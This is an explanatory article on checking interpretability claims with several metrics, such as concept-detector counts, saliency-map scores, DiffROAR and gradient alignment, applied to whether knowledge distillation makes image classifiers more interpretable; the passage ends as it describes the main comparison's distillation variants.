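# Using several interpretability metrics as a robustness check

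## Why would anyone measure interpretability in more than one way?

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which a person can understand what a model does and why. Researchers often train one neural network in the ordinary way and another with a new method, then claim that the new method gives the more interpretable network. To support this claim, they need an interpretability score for each network, so they have to decide what counts as interpretable.

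Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, saw little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it, and later work has mostly added more measures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications on scoring explanations, merged their metrics into 41 groups, and still found no consensus on which ones are appropriate. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, list the lack of unified metrics among the few points on which earlier surveys agree. People also use the term itself differently. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers, seven of whom treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable,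 while the others distinguished between them.

The choice of measure can decide which network looks best. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares versions of a network that learn to predict scores people had assigned to examples. The plain version had the lowest mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the assigned one. But it came last on a measure of whether the predictions keep the examples in the right order. A version with interpretability constraints built into its architecture did best on that measure. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have missed the disagreement.

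In a multi-metric check, which has become common, researchers repeat a comparison under several metrics and treat agreement as a sign that the claim is robust. "Robust" here means that the conclusion holds when the metric changes. This differs from adversarial robustness, which is a network's resistance to inputs altered to fool it.

### What there is to measure

An image classifier of the kind at issue here is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit computes a number from the outputs of the layer before it, and that number is its activation. In a convolutional network a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its activations form a grid, the activation map, which shows where in the image the unit responds. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into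 probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Some metrics use units and their activation maps. Others use the input, usually through a saliency map, which scores each pixel (or each word, in a text) by how much it mattered to the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes the usual method, which is to take the gradient of the correct class's output with respect to the input. The pixels with large values are those where a change would move the output most. He also warns that such a map is only a local explanation, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

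Interpretability is a construct, the property one wants to know about. A metric is a procedure that turns a model or its explanations into a number meant to track that property, as an exam mark is meant to track mathematical ability. These terms come from psychological testing. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies them to explanations of neural networks and points out that the construct is often inaccessible, so nobody can check a metric against it directly.

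*Network Dissection* (2017) shows how a construct becomes a metric. It defines interpretability as the alignment of a network's units with concepts that people can name, such as "dog" or "sky", and measures how well each unit's activations pick out the image regions that people have labelled with each concept. On this definition, two networks can classify equally well but differ greatly in interpretability. The definition is workable, but it is one of many, and a unit's alignment with "dog" does not by itself explain why the network called a particular picture a wolf.

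### Several properties under one name

Lipton argues that "interpretability" does not refer to a single property. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training it. He then divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is well understood, with a proof that it converges to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualisations, saliency maps and lists of similar examples.

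The distinctions matter because which model counts as more interpretable can depend on the definition. Lipton thinks the old claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency. But a linear model often needs heavily engineered input features to match a deep network's performance, and these features mean little to a human reader, while the deep network uses more or less raw pixels or words. The linear model may well be less decomposable as a result. Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability is meaningful only if it specifies a definition.

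If he is right, two metrics can disagree about a pair of networks without either being wrong. The multi-metric check is still useful, because a training method that does well under several definitions has achieved something more general than a better score on one favoured metric.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect to see. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing system whose strategy is described by a second model, trained to imitate explanations from human players. Its descriptions may sound right and still not reflect how the system decides. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that faithfulness and plausibility need not correlate. They explain that someone judging a heatmap by eye cannot tell whether an unexpected highlighted region means that the map is wrong about the model or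 that the model is relying on the wrong thing. The viewer may then lose trust in a sound model or, worse, gain trust in a flawed one.

Interpretability metrics differ in the same way. Some compare a saliency map with the region where people say the object is, which rewards plausibility. Others remove the highlighted pixels and check how much predictive power is lost, which is meant to measure faithfulness.

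### Where the people are

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they involve the people who are supposed to do the understanding.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. If the system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher has doctors use it and checks whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

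Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations. Given an explanation and an input, they might instead predict the model's output or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy and involves no human subjects, which makes it much cheaper. The metrics that vision researchers most often combine are all of this kind: counts of concept detectors (units that match a human-named concept), scores for saliency maps, and measures of whether input gradients follow the features that people see. Some of these metrics rely on images that people have labeled, but none of them tests whether a person understands the network any better.

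Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate for classes of models, or for formal criteria, that somebody has already validated with people, though they also allow them for methods still at an early stage and where experiments on people would be unethical. Agreement among several proxies doesn't show that any of them tracks human understanding, which has to be tested separately. *Clarity* (2026) proposes a new metric for concept bottleneck models, which classify by first predicting human-named concepts, and reports a study with 50 participants on whether the metric fits human perception. One reason it gives for a new metric is that many of these models had similar binary accuracy, a popular score, although their concept predictions differed substantially in precision and sparsity.

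### Two ways of softening a label

The training methods in the worked case are knowledge distillation and label smoothing. Both change the target a network learns to match, and researchers introduced both to improve accuracy, not interpretability.

Ordinarily the target is a hard label, with probability one on the correct class and zero on the rest. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities $p$ and the target $q$,

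$$\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

which is small when the network puts its probability where the target does. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, the 2015 paper that proposed label smoothing, points to a drawback. With a hard label the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others, so the network learns to be overconfident. Label smoothing mixes the hard label $y$ with the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every one of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. If $\sigma$ is the softmax and $z$ the network's logits, the loss is

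$$L_{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(z), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(z), u).$$

This is equivalent to training on the single mixed label $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha u$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, each wrong class receives a probability of 0.0001. Accuracy rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

Knowledge distillation takes its softer target from another network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, start from the observation that a trained classifier's wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than its passing for a carrot. So they train a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Because the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes are often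 close to zero, they divide all the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and a $T$ above one spreads the probabilities out. With $z_s$ for the student's logits and $z_t$ for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L_{KD} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(z_s), y) + \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{CE}(\sigma(z_s/T), \sigma(z_t/T)).$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Training a small network to match a large one's soft targets can greatly improve its accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets.

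A three-class example shows how the targets differ. The smoothed label below uses $\alpha = 0.3$, as in a worked example in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), and the hypothetical teacher has logits of 6, 3 and −2.

| Target for a picture of a BMW | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed label | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Teacher, $T = 1$ | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
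| Teacher, $T = 3$ | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.048 |

Unlike the smoothed label, the teacher's label gives the truck and the carrot different probabilities. At $T = 1$ the two loss functions differ only in that one uses the teacher's probabilities and the other uses the uniform distribution, so comparing them comes close to isolating what the teacher adds. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) used this contrast to argue that distillation makes networks more interpretable, and they repeated the comparison between distilled and ordinary networks under several metrics.

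### Three different things called a robustness check

"We checked that the result is robust to the choice of metric" can describe quite different amounts of work.

The least demanding robustness check changes a setting within one metric. For example, counting concept detectors requires a threshold for how much a unit's activations must overlap a labelled region. Han and colleagues set that threshold at 0.05 and then tried others. This is worth doing because a result that disappears when the threshold changes was probably an artifact of the threshold.

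A researcher can also switch to a variant in the same family, which computes the same idea differently. For example, a score that compares saliency maps with known regions might sort pixels into two or three categories, and might report precision or recall. The 41 groups of Dembinsky and colleagues are a rough guide to which metrics belong to the same family.

The researcher can also change the definition of interpretability. Counting concept detectors treats it as a match between units and concepts, while gradient alignment treats it as a match between input gradients and what people see in the image. Only this kind of change tests whether the conclusion depends on how interpretability is defined, because different thresholds and variants within one family of metrics all rest on the same definition.

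It is not always clear whether a second metric is a variant of the first or a new definition. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, mean absolute error and correct ordering led to opposite conclusions about the plain network. The two measures look like variants, since both compare predicted scores with assigned ones. But the paper holds that a concept's meaning lies in the ordering and that the exact values are incidental, and on that view only correct ordering measures the right thing. Whether the two are variants therefore depends on how one defines the construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, similarly argues that in AI evaluation generally, it is difficult to tell a failure of measurement from a disagreement about what to measure without a precise account of the concept.

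Some papers report several metrics without using them as a robustness check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports four for an architecture that routes its predictions through a module of named concepts. One measures whether the module detects the right concepts, and another measures what fraction of the output it accounts for. The four metrics are parts of a specification, so the architecture could pass three and fail the fourth without any conflict between them. In a robustness check, the metrics are supposed to be rival or overlapping measures of the same thing, and their agreement is the evidence that a result is robust.

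If a conclusion holds under several definitions of interpretability, what does that agreement support? When would the metrics have agreed even if the training method had not improved interpretability?

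## What do concept-detector counts, saliency metrics and gradient alignment measure?

Agreement between metrics is hard to judge without knowing what each one computes. Treating a higher score as "more interpretable" also requires an extra assumption for each metric, which is easier to see once the calculation is laid out.

### Counting concept detectors

Counting concept detectors requires images on which people have marked where each concept appears. For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues merged five labelled collections into one, called Broden. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels follow the outline of the thing they name, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

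The network needs no further training. For each unit in a layer, usually the last convolutional one, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels. The map is much coarser than the image, so this step (bilinear interpolation) fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours.
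4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. They form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.
5. Compare the masks with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

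Both sums run over all images in the data set that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. Each pair of unit and concept therefore gets a single score pooled across those images. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the regions labelled "dog" cover 300, and the two overlap in 18. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 18 = 382 pixels, so the IoU is 18/382, or 0.047. The unit counts as a dog detector at the cut-off of 0.04 but not at 0.05, the cut-off Han and colleagues used.

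These cut-offs look very low, since 82 of the 100 pixels in the mask lie outside any dog. They are low partly because the mask is small by construction. If it covers 0.5% of the pixels counted and the concept covers 10%, the score is only 0.05 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Common, large concepts are therefore hard to match, however reliably the unit responds to them.

Some labels, such as "kitchen", also cover whole images, so they have no outline for a unit to match. To pass the 0.04 threshold for such a label, the unit's mask has to cover at least 4% of the pixels in the kitchen images, which is eight times its average rate of 0.5%. A scene detector therefore only has to be unusually active in a certain kind of picture, while an object detector also has to be active in the right place, yet each adds one to the total.

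Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks' ranking stable. Three networks they trained from different random starting points also had similar counts, so small differences in initialisation do not seem to affect the measure much.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also checked the labels. They looked at 15 images with the patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the labels written by other people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures to which early units respond. These results are reasonably good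 support for the labels in late layers, but they don't show whether anyone understands a network with 300 detectors better than one with 250, which researchers assume when they treat a higher count as greater interpretability.

The concept-detector count also misses units that respond to something a person would recognise immediately but that Broden does not label.

### Rotating the units

Counting concept detectors assumes that single units represent concepts. A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image with 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A network could instead represent "dog" as a diagonal direction in that space, spread over many units, and then no single unit would match dogs particularly well.

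A case with two units shows what is at stake. Let one unit's activation $d$ rise with dogs and the other's, $s$, with sky. Now replace them with two new units,

$$u = \frac{d+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{d-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This rotates the axes. The new units hold the same information as the old ones, because adding and subtracting them gives back $d$ and $s$. If the next layer does this first, the network will make exactly the same predictions. But $u$ now responds to both dogs and sky, so its mask matches either concept less well, and the number of concept detectors may fall from two to zero.

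Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet (an early image classifier) trained on pictures of places. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer had the same discriminative power as the original. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew.

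Earlier work had found random combinations of units to be as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were generally true, the rotation should have replaced some concepts with others and left their number about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the rotation study, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected for an arbitrary basis.

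The count can fall by 80% while accuracy stays fixed, so it does not simply track accuracy. But it can also change when only the direction of the axes has changed, which is a problem when using it to compare training methods. Bau and colleagues suspect that this happened when they added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the activations in each layer during training. The network's accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%, while the number of detectors dropped significantly. Their intuition is that the rescaling makes it easy for the axes to rotate during training. If so, the network may have represented much the same concepts as before, but in a form that a count of single units does not detect.

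One response is to search for the directions instead of relying on the units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns 512 directions in ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, and runs network dissection on them. It finds 407 detectors for 269 concepts, 165 of which are scenes and 66 objects. This kind of count reflects what the layer represents in some direction, while a count of units reflects only what it represents along its axes, so a training method could improve one count without improving the other.

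The number of concept detectors also depends on the size of the layer. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more detectors appeared, although accuracy was half a point lower. Raw counts are therefore comparable only between networks of the same architecture. A fair test of a training method keeps the architecture fixed, as Han and colleagues did in their main comparison.

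### Two meanings of "unique"

Papers that use network dissection usually report both the total number of detectors and the number of "unique detectors". *Network Dissection* assigns each unit only its best-matching concept, then counts unique detectors as the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit. Han and colleagues cite *Network Dissection* for the measure but define a unique detector as a unit aligned with only one concept.

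The original definition of unique detectors counts the concepts a layer's detectors cover, while the definition of Han and colleagues counts the units that match only one concept. For example, a layer might have four detectors, of which one matches both "dog" and "cat" but matches "dog" better, two match only "dog", and one matches only "sky". The original count is two, because the best matches are "dog" and "sky", and the count of Han and colleagues is three, because three units match a single concept. If training adds ten more units that match only "dog", the original count stays at two and the other rises to thirteen.

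The published figures don't show which of the two definitions of "unique" Han and colleagues used. Their scratch model, the comparison network trained on ordinary labels, has 275 detectors in total and 162 unique ones, and either definition could produce those numbers. A reader would need to know which definition they used before comparing their unique counts with another paper's.

Their pseudocode also computes the IoU separately for each image, whereas the original pools the pixels from all images. It marks a unit as a detector of a concept as soon as the score in one image reaches 0.05. Suppose that in one image a unit's mask of 100 pixels and a dog of 300 pixels overlap in 40, which gives an IoU of 40/360, or 0.11. A second image also contains a dog of 300 pixels, but the unit's mask covers 500 pixels of background and misses the dog. The pooled IoU is 40/(360 + 800), or 0.034, so the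 original procedure would not count the unit as a dog detector at either cut-off. The pseudocode would, because the IoU in the first image is above 0.05.

Taken literally, this rule would turn nearly every unit into a detector of many concepts, since Broden has thousands of images and a good overlap in one of them is enough. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 275, so the pseudocode may well be a simplification of code that pooled the scores in the original way. Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to all their networks, which partly protects the comparison between them. They also repeated the count with activation thresholds from the top 0.1% to the top 1%, and with IoU cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.05, where 0.05 was their main cut-off and the strictest they tried.

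### Saliency maps compared with marked regions

The simplest way to score a saliency map is to compare it with the pixels the network ought to use, but nobody knows which pixels those are for ordinary photographs. Tjoa and Guan (2020) avoided this problem in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by generating their own images.

The images look like simple cartoons of cells and fall into ten classes. Three classes are round cells with a plain interior, a bar or a plus sign. Three are rectangular cells that differ only in border colour, three are round cells with one, three or eight tails, and one class has no cell. The program that draws each image also draws its correct heatmap, which has three regions: background, location (the body of the cell) and distinguishing features, such as the bar or the coloured border.

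To score a saliency map, Tjoa and Guan first add up the colour channels at each pixel and divide by the largest absolute value, which puts the map between −1 and 1. They then sort the pixels into five bands using two thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$. A pixel above $t_2$ gets the value 2 (distinguishing), a pixel between $t_1$ and $t_2$ gets 1 (location), and a pixel between $-t_1$ and $t_1$ gets 0. Pixels that a method marks as evidence against the prediction get −1 or −2. The correct heatmap contains only 0, 1 and 2.

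A true positive is a pixel outside the background whose band is exactly right. It isn't enough to highlight the bar; the map has to highlight it more strongly than the rest of the cell. A false negative is a pixel of the cell that the map leaves at 0. False positives are background pixels that the map highlights and cell pixels in the wrong band. From these come the usual ratios,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

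along with the share of all pixels in the correct band and the false positive rate.

Consider an image of 100 pixels in which 70 are background, 20 show the cell's body and 10 show its distinguishing feature. A saliency map sorts them like this:

| Correct region | Map value 0 | Map value 1 | Map value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (70) | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| Location (20) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Distinguishing (10) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

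There are 8 + 6 = 14 true positives and 10 + 2 = 12 false negatives, so recall is 14/26, or 0.54. The false positives are the 7 background pixels and the 4 cell pixels in the wrong band, and precision is 14/25, or 0.56. The share of correct pixels is 77%, mostly because the background is large and easy. (The written definition of a false positive also fits the 12 missed pixels, since their value is wrong too. On that reading precision drops to 14/37, or 0.38.)

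The results depend on the thresholds, so Tjoa and Guan lower them in small steps, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.025 and 0.225, and report the average and best scores over all the steps.

A higher score means a more interpretable network only if the saliency method faithfully shows which pixels the network uses and a sensible network would use the pixels that the designers marked. Tjoa and Guan concede that there may be no unique way to define the correct heatmap. A network that tells three tails from eight by looking only at the tails has arguably found the right solution, but its heatmap would lose recall for every body pixel it didn't highlight.

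Tjoa and Guan built the scores to compare saliency methods. They ran eight methods on each of three network architectures and looked for the methods that came closest to the correct heatmaps. Han and colleagues instead fixed the method, the plain gradient, and compared two networks. This is reasonable, but the score depends on both the network and the method. In Tjoa and Guan's results, all three architectures classified at least 95% of the images correctly, but the plain gradient had its highest recall on AlexNet, while ResNet produced the sparsest maps and very low average scores. The higher recall is weak evidence that AlexNet is the most interpretable of the three, because its maps are denser, and dense maps leave fewer pixels of the cell unmarked.

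Other metrics of this kind differ mainly in how they are calculated. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) uses relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside a marked region, and relevance rank accuracy, the share of its top-ranked pixels that fall inside that region. For text, Han and colleagues compare the importance scores of words in film reviews with labels that mark each word as positive or negative.

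### Saliency maps compared with retrained networks

Tjoa and Guan object to metrics that delete pixels and measure the change in the network's performance, because the pixels that matter most to the computation may not be the ones a person finds relevant. A defender of such metrics would reply that this is an advantage, because nobody has to decide in advance which pixels the network should use.

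DiffROAR is a metric of this type, and Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed it to test an assumption behind most gradient-based explanations. The assumption is that pixels with larger input gradients are more relevant to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. The test has four steps. Train a network and, for each image, rank the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Make two altered copies of the data set, one that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy. Then subtract the test accuracies:

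$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the network trained on the top 20% of pixels, as ranked by gradient, reaches 62% accuracy and the one trained on the bottom 20% reaches 55%, the score at $k = 20$ is +7 percentage points, which means the highest-ranked pixels were more useful. If the accuracies are 50% and 58%, the score is −8, which means the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful. A random ranking has an expected score of zero.

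Retraining is used because an image with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything the original network has seen. If that network did badly on such images, the cause could be their unfamiliarity rather than the loss of important pixels. A new network can learn from the pixels that remain. The score then measures how much information about the class the selected pixels contain for a network of that architecture. It is only indirect evidence about the original network's decisions, because the new network may learn to use those pixels differently.

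Shah and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from inputs altered to fool them. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were worse for classification than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores on both data sets, and the scores were higher when the alterations used in training were stronger.

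Not all standard networks failed. Simple fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers had positive scores without adversarial training, though adversarially trained versions scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10$. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the standard networks were mostly no better than a random ranking.

Gradients can highlight parts of an image that barely affect a network's predictions, so a negative score doesn't show that the network relies on strange features. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with BlockMNIST, a data set in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the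 square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both kinds of network were using the digit. But the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient also highlights the pattern's position because the digit appears there in other images. To test this, they always placed the digit at the top, and the gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of it for a simplified data set in which the class signal can appear in any of several positions. For one-hidden-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could appear and zero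 everywhere else.

On BlockMNIST, then, the standard and adversarially trained networks used the same part of the image, but they differed in how well their input gradients revealed it. A higher DiffROAR therefore means "more interpretable" only in the sense that the network is easier to explain with input gradients. That property is useful when gradients are the available tool, but a network without it might be easy to explain with another tool.

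Han and colleagues describe the metric slightly differently, as the difference in predictive power after removing the top and the bottom $k$ percent of pixels. Removing the top 30% is the same as keeping the bottom 70%, so the subtraction has to be reversed for a higher score to be better. The change is otherwise harmless, because they average over nine values of $k$ from 10% to 90%, and replacing each $k$ with $100-k$ gives the same nine values. The averaging is more of a concern, because it can hide the failure at small $k$ that Shah and colleagues found. For example, a network that scores −8 at 10, 20 and 30% and +5 at the other six values has a positive average of about 0.7.

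### Gradients that look like the picture

The third approach looks at the input gradient itself. Some researchers use the gradient of a logit and others use the gradient of the loss, and the two are closely related. For an image with label $y$ the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, and by the definition of the softmax $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Because the entries of $y$ add up to one, the loss becomes

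$$L = -\sum_k y_k z_k + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to a single logit gives $\partial L / \partial z_k = -y_k + p_k$, since the derivative of the last term is the softmax probability $p_k$. Each logit depends on the pixels $x$, so the chain rule yields

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k.$$

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, and the weights are the network's errors. Suppose a network gives a picture of a BMW the probabilities 0.70 for BMW, 0.25 for garbage truck and 0.05 for carrot. The weights are −0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. They always add up to zero, so one can rewrite the sum as a set of contrasts:

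$$\nabla_x L = 0.25\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{truck}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{BMW}}) + 0.05\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{carrot}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{BMW}})$$

Most of this gradient reflects what separates a BMW from a truck. If the network were more confident, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the gradient would be much smaller, and the truck would have twice the carrot's weight instead of five times. So a picture of the loss gradient depends partly on how the network spreads its probability over the wrong classes, even if the logit gradients stay the same. Distillation and label smoothing both change that spread.

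Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known claim about such pictures in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They displayed loss gradients as images and observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks align well with features people perceive, such as edges. They presented this as an unexpected benefit of adversarial training. The evidence was visual, so readers must judge the alignment by looking at the images. Han and colleagues used the same method for distilled networks, with gradients for ImageNet and handwritten digits.

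Looking at the maps can reveal an effect, and this one is striking, but it is a weak way to measure it. It doesn't show how large a difference is in numbers or how it varies across images, and the viewer usually knows which network is expected to do better. Good-looking maps can also mislead. Shah and colleagues cite earlier tests in which researchers randomised a network's parameters or its training labels. The plain gradient passed these tests, but several methods that produce cleaner maps gave much the same output after randomisation, so their maps could hardly have reflected what the network had learned.

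Etmann and colleagues turned the observation into a number in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). They measure the alignment between an image and its saliency map, which for them is the gradient of the winning logit. With $g$ for that gradient, one can write such an alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g \rangle|}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

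where $\langle x, g \rangle$ multiplies the image and the gradient pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the gradient's length. For an image of four pixels, $x = (3, 0, 4, 0)$, a gradient of $(0.3, 0, 0.4, 0)$ is a fainter copy of the image. The sum is 2.5, the length is 0.5, and the score is 5, the highest this image allows. A gradient of $(0, 0.4, 0.3, 0)$ has the same length but puts its largest value on a dark pixel, and its score is 2.4. Brighter images score higher under this formula, which does no harm when two networks see the same images.

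The connection with adversarial robustness is easiest to see in a linear model with two classes, which decides by the sign of $\langle w, x \rangle$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so its alignment score is $|\langle x, w \rangle| / \lVert w \rVert$. This is also its adversarial robustness at $x$, the distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. Etmann and colleagues say that the connection is strictly true for linear models and becomes stronger in practice the closer a network is to linear. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) restates their theorem for networks in general, which gives an upper bound on an approximate measure of robustness. The bound uses a similar alignment score, computed from the gradient of the difference between two logits.

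*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) measures gradient alignment by classifying the gradient maps as if they were images and recording the accuracy, on the idea that a well-aligned map is recognisable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares the input gradient with the direction of small change that would most increase the image's probability under the data distribution. It scores the resemblance with LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. This score rises with adversarial robustness up to an intermediate level and then falls, so the most robust networks are not the best aligned. It could therefore rank two very robust networks differently from a score that compares the gradient with the image itself.

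All of these assume that a network whose gradients resemble what people see is using the features that people see. BlockMNIST gives a reason to doubt this, because the meaningless square pattern is visible in every image. A gradient that follows the pattern's lines therefore aligns better with the image, even though the network ignores the pattern when it classifies. Detecting this requires knowing which parts of the image matter, which a comparison with the raw image does not show.

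The table shows what goes into each metric. Only the count of concept detectors doesn't use input gradients in the versions that Han and colleagues and the other researchers described here ran. The other four metrics all use them, which affects how much independent evidence the five can give.

| Metric | What it takes as input | What counts as the right answer | Uses input gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
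| Concept-detector count | Activation maps of the units in one layer | Regions that people labelled with a concept | No |
| Five-band scores | Saliency maps for synthetic images | Regions that the image generator marked as background, location or distinguishing | Yes, if the saliency method does; the plain gradient in Han and colleagues |
| DiffROAR | A ranking of pixels by saliency | The class labels, through the accuracy of retrained networks | Yes, in both Shah and colleagues and Han and colleagues |
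| Loss gradients judged by eye | Pictures of the loss gradient | The viewer's sense of which features matter | Yes |
| Computed alignment score | The gradient of a logit and the image | The image itself, or in some versions a property of the data | Yes |

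## Did the claim that distillation improves interpretability survive a change of metric?

Han and colleagues based their claim on counts of concept detectors, then checked it with five-band scores, DiffROAR, loss gradients and a test on text. The distilled network did better than the one trained from scratch in every test. But most of the gain in the main count came from scene detectors, and the researchers never applied the different measures to the same pair of networks. A 2026 study that used object masks also found that interpretability fell at the same distillation setting that Han and colleagues used for their main result.

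### The main comparison

In the main comparison, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student in three ways: on ordinary labels, with label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$), and by distillation from a ResNet-34 teacher, a deeper network of the same family already trained to classify ImageNet. Distillation used a temperature of 4 and put half of the loss weight on the teacher's probabilities ($\alpha = 0.5$). Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the images. They repeated every run from three starting points, counted the detectors in the last convolutional layer and averaged the results.

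They also tried five other kinds of distillation. In attention transfer, the student matches the teacher's activation maps, averaged over the units of a layer. In factor transfer, it matches a compressed version of the teacher's features. Contrastive representation distillation (CRD) maximizes the information shared between the two networks' representations, and self-supervision distillation (SSKD) adds signals from a task that needs no labels. In self-distillation, the teacher is another ResNet-18.

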